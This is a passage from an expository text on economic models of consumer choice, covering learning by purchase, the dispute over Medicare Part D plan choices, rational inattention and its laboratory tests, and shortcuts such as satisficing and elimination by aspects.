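Buyers get some of their information by using what they buy. The standard way to model this is Bayesian updating, in which the buyer combines earlier beliefs with each new experience, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. Ching, Erdem and Keane (2013), in *Learning Models*, describe the formulas. If the buyer's belief about a product's typical value has variance v, and individual experiences vary around that value with variance s, then after n purchases the variance of the belief is

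1 / (1/v + n/s).

Suppose 0.8 of A's variance of 1 comes from the buyer not knowing its typical value, and 0.2 from differences between individual units. After one purchase, the first part shrinks from 0.8 to 1 / (1/0.8 + 1/0.2) = 0.16. The total variance falls to 0.36 and the penalty to 0.3 × 0.36 ≈ 0.11. If the purchase turned out as expected, A's certainty equivalent rises from 3.0 to 3.19. After two such purchases it is 3.21, above B's 3.2.

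A buyer who maximises the value of today's purchase chooses product B, learns nothing about product A, and chooses B again next time. A logit buyer chooses A about a third of the time at first, and so finds out what it is like.

A maximiser who plans ahead might also try A. This means giving up 0.2 today, the difference between 3.2 for B and 3.0 for A. After one purchase, the buyer can keep buying A if it was good or return to B if it wasn't. With these beliefs, that choice is worth about 0.32 on average at the next purchase. If the buyer adds up certainty equivalents over purchases, one future purchase is enough to justify trying A.

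Chance plays a large part in what people learn. If the first unit of A gives a value of only 2.5, the buyer's estimate of its typical value drops from 3.3 to 2.66. A's certainty equivalent is then 2.55, below even C's, and the buyer may never buy A again and so never learn that the first unit was unusual. As Ching and colleagues point out, people who start with identical beliefs can therefore end up with different brand preferences. A survey of their tastes would find real differences that came from luck.

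*A Multiattribute Model of Consumer Choice During Product Learning* (1985) fitted a logit model to choices in a grocery shopping game. In the model, the attribute levels people expected changed as they learned about the products. The results supported most of the model, but not its assumption that each attribute's importance stays the same.

Tülin Erdem and Michael Keane developed a much fuller version in *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (1996). Buyers in their model learn about a brand's quality from using it and seeing its advertisements, both of which give noisy signals. Each brand's V is its expected utility now plus the expected value of later choices, given what the buyer might learn from the purchase. The errors are Gumbel, so the probabilities still follow the logit formula. The value of later choices is hard to calculate, and Erdem and Keane did so by working backwards from a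 final week.

They fitted the model to 51 weeks of liquid detergent purchases by 167 households in Sioux Falls, South Dakota. Devices on the households' televisions recorded which advertisements each household could have seen. Three of the seven brands entered the market during the three years covered by the full data, so some brands were less familiar than others.

The estimates implied that buyers dislike uncertainty about quality. This gives another explanation for the loyalty that Guadagni and Little found among coffee buyers. A household may keep buying a brand because it knows what it will get, even if it expects an unfamiliar brand to be slightly better.

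Erdem and Keane compared their learning model with one that used a loyalty variable like Guadagni and Little's. On a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, the loyalty model scored 7,531. The learning model scored 7,384 if buyers considered only the current week and 7,378 if they planned ahead. Adding learning therefore improved the fit much more than adding planning did. The estimate of buyers' patience was imprecise. The estimated weekly discount factor (the weight on next week's utility relative to this week's) was 1.001, with a standard error of 0.02. A value two standard errors lower would mean that buyers value utility a year away at only 13% of utility today.

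Advertising had no significant effect in the loyalty model. In the learning model, raising a household's weekly chance of seeing an advertisement for the detergent Surf from 23% to 70% had little effect for about four months, but a substantial one after seven or eight. Each advertisement was a weak signal, so it took many to change a buyer's beliefs. The effect was larger for a hypothetical new brand, about which buyers had more to learn.

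Ching and colleagues acknowledge that such data can separate learning, habit and lasting taste only if the form of each is restricted. Gary Chamberlain proved in 1984 that sufficiently flexible differences in taste can always produce the same purchase patterns as an effect of past purchases on present ones. The learning model's good fit is therefore evidence for it only over the particular loyalty model it was compared with.

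### Testing expected utility with drug insurance

Insurance is a rare chance to test the formula for risky products, because its uncertain attribute is measured in dollars. Medicare Part D, the US government's prescription drug benefit for older people, began in 2006 and is sold through competing private plans. Buyers know each plan's premium, but what they pay at the pharmacy depends on which drugs they turn out to need. The standard plan paid nothing towards the first $250 of drug costs, 75% of costs from there to $2,500, nothing between $2,500 and $5,100 (the "donut hole") and 95% above that. A typical buyer could choose from more than 40 plans that covered only drugs.

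Abaluck and Gruber (2011), in *Choice Inconsistencies among the Elderly*, began with exponential utility and normally distributed costs, as Roberts and Urban had. A plan's certainty equivalent then falls by its premium, its expected out-of-pocket cost and a penalty for variance. Apart from quality, this gives

V = −b × (premium + expected out-of-pocket cost + r × variance / 2)

where b is the weight of a dollar. The formula makes three predictions about the logit weights:

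- Premiums and expected out-of-pocket costs have the same weight, because a dollar is a dollar.
- Variance has a negative weight if buyers are risk averse.
- Deductibles, donut hole coverage and other financial features have no weight of their own, because the costs already include their effects.

Abaluck and Gruber used pharmacy claims for 477,393 people to calculate what each person's 2006 prescriptions would have cost under every available plan. They measured the variance in cost using 200 people with similar prescriptions the year before. Only 12.2% of buyers had chosen the plan that turned out cheapest for them, and the average buyer could have saved 30.9%. Risk aversion did not explain this, since over 70% could have chosen a cheaper plan with no more variance.

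The logit weights, estimated from a sample of 95,742 people, violated all three predictions. With controls for the insurer, the weight was −0.499 per $100 of premium but only −0.096 per $100 of out-of-pocket cost. If a plan charges $100 more in premiums and saves the buyer $300 at the pharmacy, its V changes by −0.499 + 3 × 0.096 = −0.21, so its odds of being chosen fall by about a fifth even though it saves the buyer $200 overall. The weight on variance was close to zero. Buyers also seemed willing to pay over $300 for full donut hole coverage, on top of whatever it saved them.

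One possible explanation is that buyers did not know what their costs would be. The calculation used prescriptions that people filled after choosing a plan, and the estimated weight on a cost that buyers cannot foresee will be too small, like the weight on quality in the earlier example. But someone who has just been diagnosed with cancer can foresee costs that could not be predicted from last year's prescriptions. Abaluck and Gruber estimated that people had anticipated about 58% of this otherwise unpredictable part of their costs. After allowing for this, they found that the premium still had 4.4 times the weight of out-of-pocket costs, but the weight on variance became clearly negative. The evidence that buyers ignore risk was therefore much weaker than the evidence that they neglect out-of-pocket costs.

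They concluded that buyers would have been better off by 27% of their costs if they had all chosen rationally.

### The dispute over the drug plans

Ketcham, Kuminoff and Powers (2015), in *Which Models Can We Trust to Evaluate Consumer Decision Making?*, repeated Abaluck and Gruber's analysis with the government's enrolment records. The original data did not record which plan people had chosen, so Abaluck and Gruber had inferred it from what people paid at the pharmacy. When several plans matched, they picked one at random, with probability proportional to national enrolment.

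Abaluck and Gruber originally found that about 10% of people bought donut hole coverage whatever they spent on drugs. In the government records, the share was 5.7% at the 10th percentile of spending and 23.3% at the 85th, so people who stood to gain from the coverage were more likely to buy it. In a reply with the same title as the original article, Abaluck and Gruber (2016) accepted that their figure had overstated the case, but added that 78% of the people who would have saved money with the coverage still did not have it, and lost an average of $590.

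Ketcham and colleagues objected mainly that the test depends on the assumed form of utility. A violation may mean that buyers made mistakes or that the formula for V is wrong. The researchers therefore looked for choices that no sensible utility function could justify, where a buyer chose one plan although another was at least as good in every respect and better in one. If buyers care only about average cost and variance, 27% of choices between 2006 and 2010 pass this second test. If buyers may also prefer one insurer to another for any reason, 79% pass.

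The second figure is less reassuring than it seems because, as Abaluck and Gruber replied, a buyer who pays thousands of dollars extra for a plan still passes the test if the plan comes from a different insurer. A difference in insurer can't explain choices within a single insurer's range, yet even there, 38% of the buyers who could choose an inferior plan in 2006 did so, compared with 46% under random choice. By 2010 the share had fallen to 23%.

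A more damaging test used something buyers never saw, the encrypted code for each plan in the government data. Ketcham and colleagues added to V the number of times each character appeared in the code, and the model implied that buyers would pay $106 to replace two r's with two x's. By the same calculation, they would pay $89 for generic drug coverage in the donut hole and $15 to remove a $250 deductible. Abaluck and Gruber objected that the codes are not random, since they vary systematically between insurers and plans. But deductibles vary systematically too, and may also stand in for something the model leaves out. The $306 for full donut hole coverage is harder to dismiss, because it is nearly three times the largest figure for a meaningless character.

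The gap between premiums and out-of-pocket costs survived in everyone's estimates. The losses below are percentages of buyers' total costs.

| Estimates for 2006 | Weight on $100 of premium | Weight on $100 out of pocket | Ratio | Loss if the random part is error | Loss if it is taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original article | −0.499 | −0.096 | 5.2 | 27% | Not reported |
| Critique, insurers' contract codes | −0.562 | −0.102 | 5.5 | 27.8% | 9.2% |
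| Critique, brand names buyers see | −0.402 | −0.108 | 3.7 | 38.9% | 7.4% |
| Reply, brand names buyers see | −0.777 | −0.168 | 4.6 | 19.6% | 16.4% |

The last two columns show that the estimated loss can depend heavily on how the random part of utility is interpreted. Abaluck and Gruber treat it as error in their 27% figure, so a buyer who picks a plan for a reason outside the model is counted as making a mistake. When Ketcham and colleagues treated it as taste, about two thirds of the loss disappeared. Plan choices alone cannot show which interpretation is right, for the same reason that sales of A, B and C could not. The interpretation matters much less in the reply's estimates. Abaluck and Gruber attribute their lower figure of 19.6%, or $272 a person, to the treatment of brands, because an unexplained liking for an insurer is part of the buyer's welfare in the critique but not in their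 preferred measure.

Ketcham and colleagues also estimated the model separately by region and found that the ratio ranged from 1.1 in a group of states around Minnesota and Iowa to 12.3 in part of New England. The number of plans on offer and the age of the buyers did not explain the differences. Abaluck and Gruber consider this too strict a test for any model and find their own results stable overall. Still, New Englanders are unlikely to be that much worse at arithmetic, so the national ratio is better evidence that buyers neglect out-of-pocket costs than of how much they neglect them.

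Each side also claimed that its model predicted better. Ketcham and colleagues estimated both versions in one region and used them to predict choices in others. The version that imposed the three predictions of expected utility did as well as or better than the other on 12 of 14 measures, such as the share of people with donut hole coverage. Abaluck and Gruber answered that their more flexible version does better on measures that cover the whole pattern of choices. Both claims can be true, because a model can describe individual choices better without being better at predicting a particular total in a new market.

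Some of the disagreement may come from fitting one set of weights to everybody. In *Evaluating Consumers’ Choices of Medicare Part D Plans*, Keane, Ketcham and colleagues (2018) used a logit model in which people differ both in their tastes and in how they choose. They found that three types of buyer described the data well, and they call only one of these types "rational". An average weight on out-of-pocket costs could then be low because some buyers nearly ignore these costs, even though others weigh them correctly.

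A field experiment offers evidence that does not depend on the form of utility. Abaluck and Gruber describe how Jeffrey Kling and colleagues told a group of patients what each plan would cost them, based on their own past prescriptions. These patients were more likely to change plans and to end up with lower costs. If they had originally chosen their plans out of a well-informed preference for particular insurers, this information should have made little difference.

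## When attention and precision are costly

The patients in Kling's experiment could have worked out what each drug plan would cost. Most people don't, and this isn't necessarily a mistake, because comparing 40 plans takes time and the saving may not be worth it. If we subtract the effort of choosing from utility, a buyer who maximises the result can still choose with logit probabilities.

### Paying for precision

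Suppose a buyer values A, B and C at 3.3, 3.2 and 2.7, but needs to make an effort to pick the intended product reliably. With no effort, the buyer picks each product a third of the time. In *Probabilistic choice and procedurally bounded rationality*, Mattsson and Weibull (2002) derive the logit formula from a model of this kind, in which the effort of bringing about a desired outcome lowers utility.

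The buyer chooses the probabilities p_A, p_B and p_C to maximise

average utility − λ × (ln 3 − entropy),

where

entropy = −(p_A ln p_A + p_B ln p_B + p_C ln p_C).

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is ln 3, or 1.10, when all three products are equally likely and 0 when one is certain to be chosen. Here λ is the penalty per unit of precision and is unrelated to the λ of the nested logit model.

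The probabilities must add up to 1, so we attach a Lagrange multiplier m to that condition and differentiate with respect to p_i:

V_i − λ(ln p_i + 1) − m = 0.

Rearranging gives

ln p_i = V_i/λ − (1 + m/λ).

The last term is the same for every product, so p_i is proportional to exp(V_i/λ). Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1:

p_i = exp(V_i/λ) / (sum of exp(V/λ) over the choice set).

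This is the logit formula with a scale of 1/λ. Entropy is concave, so the solution is a maximum. The buyer never rules out C completely, because the marginal penalty for lowering a probability grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

With a λ of 1, the logit buyer does slightly better than one who makes no effort and much better than one who insists on A.

| Way of choosing | Average utility | Cost of precision | Net |
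|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.07 | 0 | 3.07 |
| Logit | 3.13 | 0.03 | 3.10 |
| Always A | 3.30 | 1.10 | 2.20 |

The entropy of the logit shares is 1.07, which equals the gap between the average V of 3.13 and the log-sum of 4.20. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2017) explain in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* that the two are equal because, when the random part of utility is taste, entropy is the average random part for the products people choose. Entropy can therefore measure either the pleasure of varied tastes or the effort saved by imprecision, depending on how the random part of utility is interpreted.

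The two readings differ when the number of products changes. If the shop stocked a second copy of everything, the log-sum would rise by ln 2, or 0.69, because each copy would have its own error. The buyer for whom precision takes effort would still get 3.10. Mattsson and Weibull (2000) point out this adjustment for the number of alternatives in the working-paper version of their article.

### Choosing what to learn

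Shoppers more often don't yet know which product is best than know that A is best and still have trouble picking it. They then have to decide how hard to look, and economists call the theory of this decision rational inattention. Christopher Sims introduced it to explain slow responses to economic news. It assumes that people cannot process all the available information but can choose what to attend to (see the review by Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021, *Rational Inattention*).

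In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), Matějka and McKay applied the theory to choices between separate products. The buyer starts with prior beliefs, which give a probability to every possible combination of product values. The buyer then decides what to find out by choosing a signal, a rule that gives the probability of each message for each combination of values. Any rule is allowed, so the buyer can study one product closely, glance at another and ignore a third. After receiving a message, the buyer updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule and takes the product with the highest expected payoff.

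This buyer maximises expected utility. The payoffs are utilities, and once the message arrives, the choice is certain unless options tie. Purchases look random only because the message can be misleading. The buyer also chooses the signal by expected utility, maximising the expected payoff minus the cost of information.

That cost is

λ × (entropy of the prior beliefs − average entropy of the beliefs after the message).

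If the buyer learns by asking yes-or-no questions at a fixed price each, the cost is proportional to the expected number of questions.

Matějka and McKay simplify the problem by noting that two different messages should never lead to the same purchase, since the buyer would be paying for a distinction without using it. Each message therefore amounts to a recommendation to buy one product. Choosing a signal is then the same as choosing P_i(v), the probability of buying product i when the values are v. Let P_i⁰ be the average of this probability over the prior beliefs. Because the cost depends on how far P_i(v) departs from that average, the Lagrange condition gains one term:

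v_i − λ ln P_i(v) + λ ln P_i⁰ − m(v) = 0.

The solution is

P_i(v) = P_i⁰ exp(v_i/λ) / (sum of P_j⁰ exp(v_j/λ) over the choice set).

Each exp(v/λ) is now multiplied by a weight, the average chance that the buyer chooses that product. Someone who buys A 90% of the time regardless of its value can do so without information, and needs it only to make that percentage depend on A's value. The average chances depend on the buyer's plan, so the two have to be found together.

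### Products that look alike

If the buyer has no reason to favour any product before studying them, all the average chances are equal, so they cancel and leave plain logit. If λ is 1, a buyer who knows that three unmarked boxes hold A, B and C, but not which is which, will choose A 40.8% of the time, B 36.9% and C 22.4%.

A buyer chooses between two products, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and picks the better one with probability p. The expected payoff is p, and the cost is λ × [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]. A small increase in p raises the payoff by the same amount and raises the cost by λ × ln[p/(1 − p)] times that amount. The payoff minus the cost is greatest when these two increases are equal, which happens when the odds of choosing the better product are exp(1/λ) to 1.

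| λ | Chance of choosing the better product | Cost of information | Payoff minus cost | The same, if the buyer learns everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.56 | −0.39 |

Guessing would give 0.50. When λ is 1, the buyer chooses wrongly more than a quarter of the time, but studying until certain would halve the net payoff. The buyer's plan was the best available even though some of the purchases turn out to be wrong.

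The theory also explains what determines the scale. Multiplying every payoff by 10 has the same effect as dividing λ by 10, so people should choose more accurately when more is at stake, but contextual utility predicts no improvement when all payoffs grow in proportion.

### When the buyer has a favourite

Now suppose the buyer believes that a familiar brand has a 60% chance of being the better of the two. With a λ of 1, the buyer chooses that brand 87.3% of the time when it is better and 48.2% of the time when it is worse, for an average of 71.6%.

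Whichever product the buyer chooses, the buyer is 73.1% sure that it is the better one, just as when the two looked alike. A stronger prior belief changes how often each message arrives, but not how sure the buyer is after receiving it. Once the prior belief in the familiar brand exceeds 73.1%, no message is worth the attention it requires, and the buyer takes the familiar brand without looking.

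An analyst who knew which product was better each time and fitted an ordinary logit model would find a constant of 0.93 in favour of the familiar brand. The constant reflects the buyer's beliefs, and would disappear if the buyer came to think the two brands equally likely to be better. The analyst might mistake it for the pleasure of owning the familiar brand, though the buyer gets no utility from the name itself.

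Beliefs also affect sales of products like D, which the plain logit formula gave 11.9% of sales even though it was worse than C in every respect. A rationally inattentive buyer who knows beforehand that D is worse never buys it. People do sometimes buy such products, perhaps because they misidentify them. *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (Engh, 2025) allows for this by making the options themselves costly to identify.

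### Copies and new arrivals

Debreu's objection to duplicates does not apply to this buyer. If the buyer knows in advance that two labels are for the same product, telling them apart has no value, so the buyer devotes no attention to it. Both copies have the same exp(v/λ) in the formula, and their average chances of being chosen add up to the single product's average chance before the copy was added. But if two products looked unrelated beforehand and turn out to have the same value, the formula treats them as separate.

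Partial similarity between options also affects choices. Matějka and McKay consider a train worth 0.5 for certain and two buses, each equally likely to be fast, and worth 1, or slow, and worth 0. If the buses always have the same speed, the traveller takes a bus on half of all trips. If their speeds are independent and λ is 0.4, the traveller takes a bus 85% of the time, although at least one bus is fast only 75% of the time, because comparing the buses is a better use of attention than checking whether both are slow. If the correlation between their speeds is below about −0.31, the traveller never takes the train.

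A new product can even make an existing one more popular. Suppose someone needs ink and thinks there is a 75% chance that their printer is model X and a 25% chance that it is model Y. A refill kit that works in both models is worth 0.5. A cheap cartridge is worth 1 if the printer is a Y and nothing if it is an X. With a λ of 1, checking the printer isn't worth the effort, so the buyer always takes the kit.

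The shop then adds a premium cartridge that has a utility of 5 in an X but −5 in a Y, which it would damage. Checking the model is now worth the effort. Buyers who find an X buy the premium cartridge, and those who find a Y buy the cheap one. The cheap cartridge's share rises from zero to 25% overall, and to 99% among owners of a Y.

Matějka and McKay prove that examples of this kind exist for any positive λ. These examples violate regularity, the rule that adding an option never makes an existing option more likely to be chosen. Every random utility model satisfies regularity, so none can describe this buyer in both situations.

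### An equivalence, for one choice at a time

Fosgerau and colleagues nevertheless prove that rational inattention and additive random utility models can produce the same choice probabilities. They start with any joint distribution of errors that meets mild conditions, and work out the average random part of the chosen products as a function of the choice probabilities. For Gumbel errors, this function is ordinary entropy. For other errors, it is a generalised entropy, which replaces ordinary entropy in calculating how much utility the buyer gives up to get information. The buyer then chooses exactly as the original random utility model predicts, once each V includes an adjustment for the product's average chance of being bought. The proof also works in the other direction, with a V of minus infinity for any product the buyer never chooses.

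The printer example is consistent with this result because the adjustment to V depends on the buyer's beliefs and on the other products in the shop, so it changes when the premium cartridge arrives. An ordinary random utility model keeps V fixed. The equivalence therefore holds only for a given set of beliefs and products, and an analyst would have to change one or the other to tell which model is right.

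The result covers the probit and nested logit models. In the nested case, learning about one product helps the buyer judge others in its nest, as when a shopper judges the freshness of all the vegetables by looking at a few. Fosgerau and colleagues simulated a choice between five products, three in one nest and two in the other, whose values were drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. With ordinary entropy as the cost function, the buyer chose the best product 28.3% of the time. With a nested cost function and a dissimilarity parameter of 0.5, this rose to 35.5%, because that function halves the cost of telling products in the same nest apart. The buyer then chose each product in the larger nest 22.1% of the time and each in the smaller nest 16.9%, although all five had the same distribution of values.

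### Attributes that take effort to evaluate

Most products have some attributes that buyers can see at once and others that take effort to assess. Turlo, Fina and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete choice in marketing through the lens of rational inattention*, call these simple and complex attributes. Their example is a car with a clear list price and a discount whose conditions are hard to check. The buyer sees the list price without effort, forms beliefs about the discount, and decides how carefully to read the conditions.

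In one of their simulations, the average buyer values the car at 2.5 units of money before subtracting the price, and λ is 0.25. The discount is equally likely to be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2. *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2018) gives a condition we can use to find out when this buyer checks. Let u be the car's value minus its final price. Never buying is best if the average of exp(u/λ) over the buyer's beliefs is at most 1, and always buying is best if the average of exp(−u/λ) is at most 1.

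These conditions give cut-offs of about 4.13 and 2.87. Above 4.13, the buyer declines without checking the discount, even though the largest discount would make a car listed at 4.2 worth buying. Below 2.87, the buyer buys without checking, even though the car may be overpriced. Between the cut-offs, the discount can change the decision. At a list price of 3.5, the buyer buys the car 2% of the time with no discount and 98% of the time with the largest. A model that gives the discount a fixed weight cannot describe this behaviour.

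Turlo and colleagues simulated 20 choices for each of 1,000 such buyers, whose tastes varied, and fitted ordinary logit models that also allowed tastes to vary. Each buyer valued a unit of money equally whether it came from a lower list price or a discount. But when a model gave list price and discount separate weights, the average weight was 9.16 on price and 4.44 on the discount. An analyst could easily conclude that buyers irrationally undervalue discounts.

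The ordinary logit model also mispredicted how a higher list price would change buyers' response to a cut in the discount. The true elasticity fell from 0.28 to 0.21, while the model predicted a rise from 0.25 to 0.29.

Turlo and colleagues add that the ordinary model greatly exaggerates how much tastes differ. The apparent exaggeration seems to be mostly a matter of units, because logit weights include the scale. In the ordinary model, the standard deviation of the price weights was 14% of their average, against a true figure of 20%. For the discount weights it was 31%, so the claim has some merit there.

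Analysts do not always know which attributes are simple. In another simulation, the correct classification fitted far better than the reverse one when utility was linear in both attributes, but the reverse one fitted just as well when Turlo and colleagues allowed every level of an attribute its own value. The method is also slow, because the computer has to solve the buyer's attention problem again for every combination of simple attributes and every set of weights it tries. The simulated choices came from the model itself, so they show what ordinary logit would get wrong if the theory were true, but not whether the theory is true.

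Rational inattention applies naturally to insurance because premiums are easy to read and future pharmacy bills are hard to work out. Turlo and colleagues describe how Brown and Jeon applied it to insurance in 2024, using a special form of prior belief that keeps the logit formula. In that model, premiums get a larger weight than out-of-pocket costs even though buyers value a dollar of each equally. The gap that Abaluck and Gruber found in Medicare choices could therefore come partly from buyers sensibly saving effort. People switched plans when Kling's team calculated the costs for them, which fits this explanation but also fits simple neglect.

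Wang (2026), in *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model*, estimated information costs without assuming a particular distribution of tastes. The data were real decisions by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do short tasks. A worker sees the pay immediately, but has to think about how hard a task such as transcribing an interview would be. The estimated information costs were close to zero when the description specified both the type and amount of work.

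| Cost of information | Average chance of taking a task | Percentage rise in that chance per 1% rise in pay |
|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 2.62% | 0.287 |
| Half as high | 8.90% | 0.068 |
| Zero | 12.87% | 0.037 |

Only the first row describes the existing market; the other two are the model's predictions. They suggest that clearer descriptions could attract far more workers than higher pay. The response to pay presumably weakens because higher pay attracts some workers by making a task worth reading about, and this effect disappears when reading takes no effort.

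### Laboratory tests of the entropy cost

Real shoppers' beliefs are hard to observe, so the clearest tests come from the laboratory. Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, showed subjects a screen of 100 red and blue balls and paid them according to how many were red. The subjects knew the probability of each possible number. They had no time limit, so anyone willing to count could get every answer right. In two of the four experiments, one that added an option and one that changed the reward, subjects earned points that raised their chance of winning a fixed prize, so each point was worth the same under expected utility.

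One experiment used a version of the printer problem in which either 49 or 51 balls were red. Option a gave 50 points for certain. Option b gave slightly more than a with 51 red balls and less with 49, so counting the balls was hardly worth the effort. Adding option c, which gave 100 points with 49 red balls and none with 51, made counting worthwhile. When there were 51 red balls, the share choosing b rose from 28.3% to 55.6%. Neither random utility nor a fixed level of attention can produce such a rise, so this is strong evidence that people adjust their attention to the available options.

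Another experiment varied the reward for a correct answer. Accuracy rose from 67% when the reward was 5 points to 75% when it was 95 points. The answers of 81% of the 52 subjects were consistent with maximising payoff minus some cost of information.

The entropy cost itself fit the data poorly. It makes the log odds of a correct answer proportional to the reward, so 67% accuracy at 5 points implies about one error in 700,000 at 95 points. That comparison averages over people with different costs, but individual subjects showed the same pattern. In 221 comparisons between reward levels, accuracy rose significantly more slowly than predicted in 66 and significantly faster in only 8. Caplin and Dean had already found in *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy* (2013) that people respond less to incentives than the entropy cost implies.

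The entropy cost also doesn't depend on how hard two situations are to tell apart. In a task where subjects only had to say whether more or fewer than about half the balls were red, it predicts the same accuracy with 51 red balls as with 60, because the payoffs are the same. But subjects made more mistakes when the number of red balls was close to the cutoff.

The prediction about prior beliefs was somewhat more accurate. When one answer became more likely, subjects who kept looking mostly ended up about as confident as before. But only about 30% of those who should have stopped looking always gave the favoured answer.

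The slow response to rewards is less of a problem for the logit formula than the effect of difficulty. Matějka and McKay show that if the total cost rises more steeply than entropy, the formula still holds within any one decision, with the marginal cost of information in place of λ. An analyst can then use it for choices at one level of stakes, but should not apply the same scale at another. No such adjustment can explain why 51 red balls are harder to judge than 60. Dean and Neligh (2023), the published version of the experiments, reports that the best-fitting model changes both features of the cost. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) starts from a cost that applies only to telling neighbouring situations apart, and derives the S-shaped curves that psychologists have long fitted to judgements of brightness and weight.

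### Is the plan harder than the choice?

A buyer who finds it too much trouble to compare three products seems unlikely to work out the best possible signal about them, which requires a probability for every combination of values and the payoff from every way of learning. If thinking takes effort, planning what to think about should too. Adding that effort to the model only raises the same problem again, because deciding how to plan would also take effort.

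A computer can often solve the problem easily, but this does not answer the objection, because shoppers do not run such programs. Caplin and colleagues describe a method that starts with a guess at the average chances, applies the formula, replaces the guess with the resulting averages, and repeats. For the buyer who thinks the familiar brand has a 60% chance of being better, a first guess of 50% becomes 54.6%, then 58.2%, and eventually 71.6%. Lewis found in *The Two-Period Rational Inattention Model* that a two-period version can also be solved very quickly.

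Turlo and colleagues suggest a better reply, that people may work out a rule once and use it many times, or learn it from experience. The computer's method resembles a habit. A buyer who favours each brand in proportion to how often they have bought it, and corrects for what they notice in the shop, would gradually approach the best plan without calculating it. Past purchases would then also predict future ones, as in the model of coffee buyers. This doesn't explain how the buyer would find the right correction on each visit.

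The brain might do that part without deliberate planning. *Rational Imprecision* (Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher, 2016) shows that a model in which reducing mistakes has an entropy cost is equivalent to a neural model in which each option's utility fluctuates and depends on the other options. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2020) gives a neural basis for a logit formula with a separate weight for each option, in which the noise depends on the time available. These results show that a mechanism could produce the right probabilities, but not that it would find the right weights in an unfamiliar situation.

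Laboratory subjects adjusted their attention in the right direction but by too little, even though they knew the probabilities and faced each problem at least 50 times. It seems reasonable to treat someone buying weekly groceries as having a nearly optimal strategy. But someone choosing a drug plan for the first time has had no chance to learn such a strategy, so the theory is better as a standard for judging the choice than as a description of how the buyer makes it.

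## Shortlists, shortcuts and the effect of the menu

Someone who faces 40 drug plans for the first time may use a simple rule to choose. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people often satisfice, meaning they look at options one at a time and take the first that is good enough.

Suppose a buyer looks at A, B and C in random order and buys the first with a V of at least 3.0. A and B both pass, so each gets half the sales, and C gets none. A's slightly higher V makes no difference. If the threshold were 3.25, only A would pass, and the buyer would behave like a maximiser.

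Satisficers respond to prices in steps. Each dollar lowers V by 0.2, so A's seller could add $1.50 to the price without losing a sale, but one more cent would lose every sale. In the logit model, the same $1.50 reduces A's share from 40.8% to 33.8%. If thresholds differ between buyers, their combined response is smoother, and a logit model may fit it quite well.

Choosing the first acceptable product can maximise expected utility if looking at another one takes time. Simon claimed that people raise their threshold for what is acceptable when good options are easy to find and lower it when they are not, rather than calculating the best threshold.

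A satisficer who has a fixed threshold and sees products in a fixed order chooses as if from a fixed ranking, with the acceptable products first, in the order the buyer sees them. A random utility model therefore fits a population of satisficers if adding a product does not change their thresholds or the order in which they see the other products, but the utilities in that model partly reflect the products' positions on the shelf.

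### Elimination by aspects

The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed another shortcut in 1972. In elimination by aspects, the buyer picks a desirable feature, drops every product without it, and repeats this until one remains. *Elimination by aspects*, an entry on BehavioralEconomics.com, describes a traveller who first drops all hotels with fewer than three stars, then compares the rest by distance from the beach.

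In Tversky's model the order of the features is random, and a feature with a larger weight is more likely to come first.

| Laptop | Features and their weights |
|---|---|
| X | Light (3), long battery life (1) |
| Y | Light (3), large screen (1) |
| Z | Low price (4) |

The weights add up to 9, counting "light" once. The buyer has a 4/9 chance of starting with low price and taking Z, a 1/9 chance of starting with battery life and taking X, and a 1/9 chance of starting with screen size and taking Y. The buyer also has a 3/9 chance of starting with lightness, dropping Z, and then choosing between X and Y by battery life or screen size, which are equally likely. X and Y therefore get 1/9 + 1/6 = 27.8% each, and Z gets 44.4%.

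Buyers choose each laptop half the time when it is paired with any one of the others, so a logit model would give each a third of sales when all three are available. Under elimination by aspects, adding Y reduces sales of X, which is also light, more than sales of Z, so the odds of choosing X over Z do not stay constant. The model still satisfies regularity, because adding a laptop never increases another's share of sales.

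The model also allows for products that are almost the same. Suppose X comes with a free mouse, a feature with a weight of 0.1. Buyers always choose X with the mouse over X without it, because nothing else distinguishes them. Against Z, the mouse raises X's share only from 50% to 4.1/8.1 = 50.6%. A logit model cannot produce both results. If 99% of buyers choose X with the mouse over X without it, and half choose plain X over Z, it implies that 99% choose X with the mouse over Z.

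The logit prediction is an instance of strong stochastic transitivity. If a first option beats a second at least half the time, and the second beats a third at least half the time, the first must beat the third at least as often as the larger of those two rates. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) concludes that an overwhelming number of studies contradict this. Elimination by aspects requires only that the first beat the third at least as often as the smaller of the two rates. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) shows that the nested logit and the probit with correlated errors have the same weaker property. In all these models, the choice between two products depends on the difference in utility divided by a measure of how different the products are, so the mouse decides the choice when the laptops are otherwise identical, even though it adds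 little utility.

Kohli and Jedidi (2015) derive the procedure from random utilities, although it looks nothing like adding up utilities. They give each feature a random utility with an extreme value distribution, the family that includes the Gumbel. This amounts to drawing a Plackett-Luce ranking of the features and using it to eliminate products. Each ranking of features gives the buyer a fixed ranking of products. The ordinary logit is the special case in which no two products share a feature.

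Shortlisting conflicts with expected utility mainly because it ignores trade-offs. A buyer who first rules out every laptop that isn't light never finds out that a slightly heavier one costs half as much.

### Products that nobody notices

Satisficers and eliminators stop looking at a product before they know everything about it, and they never look at some products at all. Marketing researchers use the term "consideration set" for the products that a buyer looks at.

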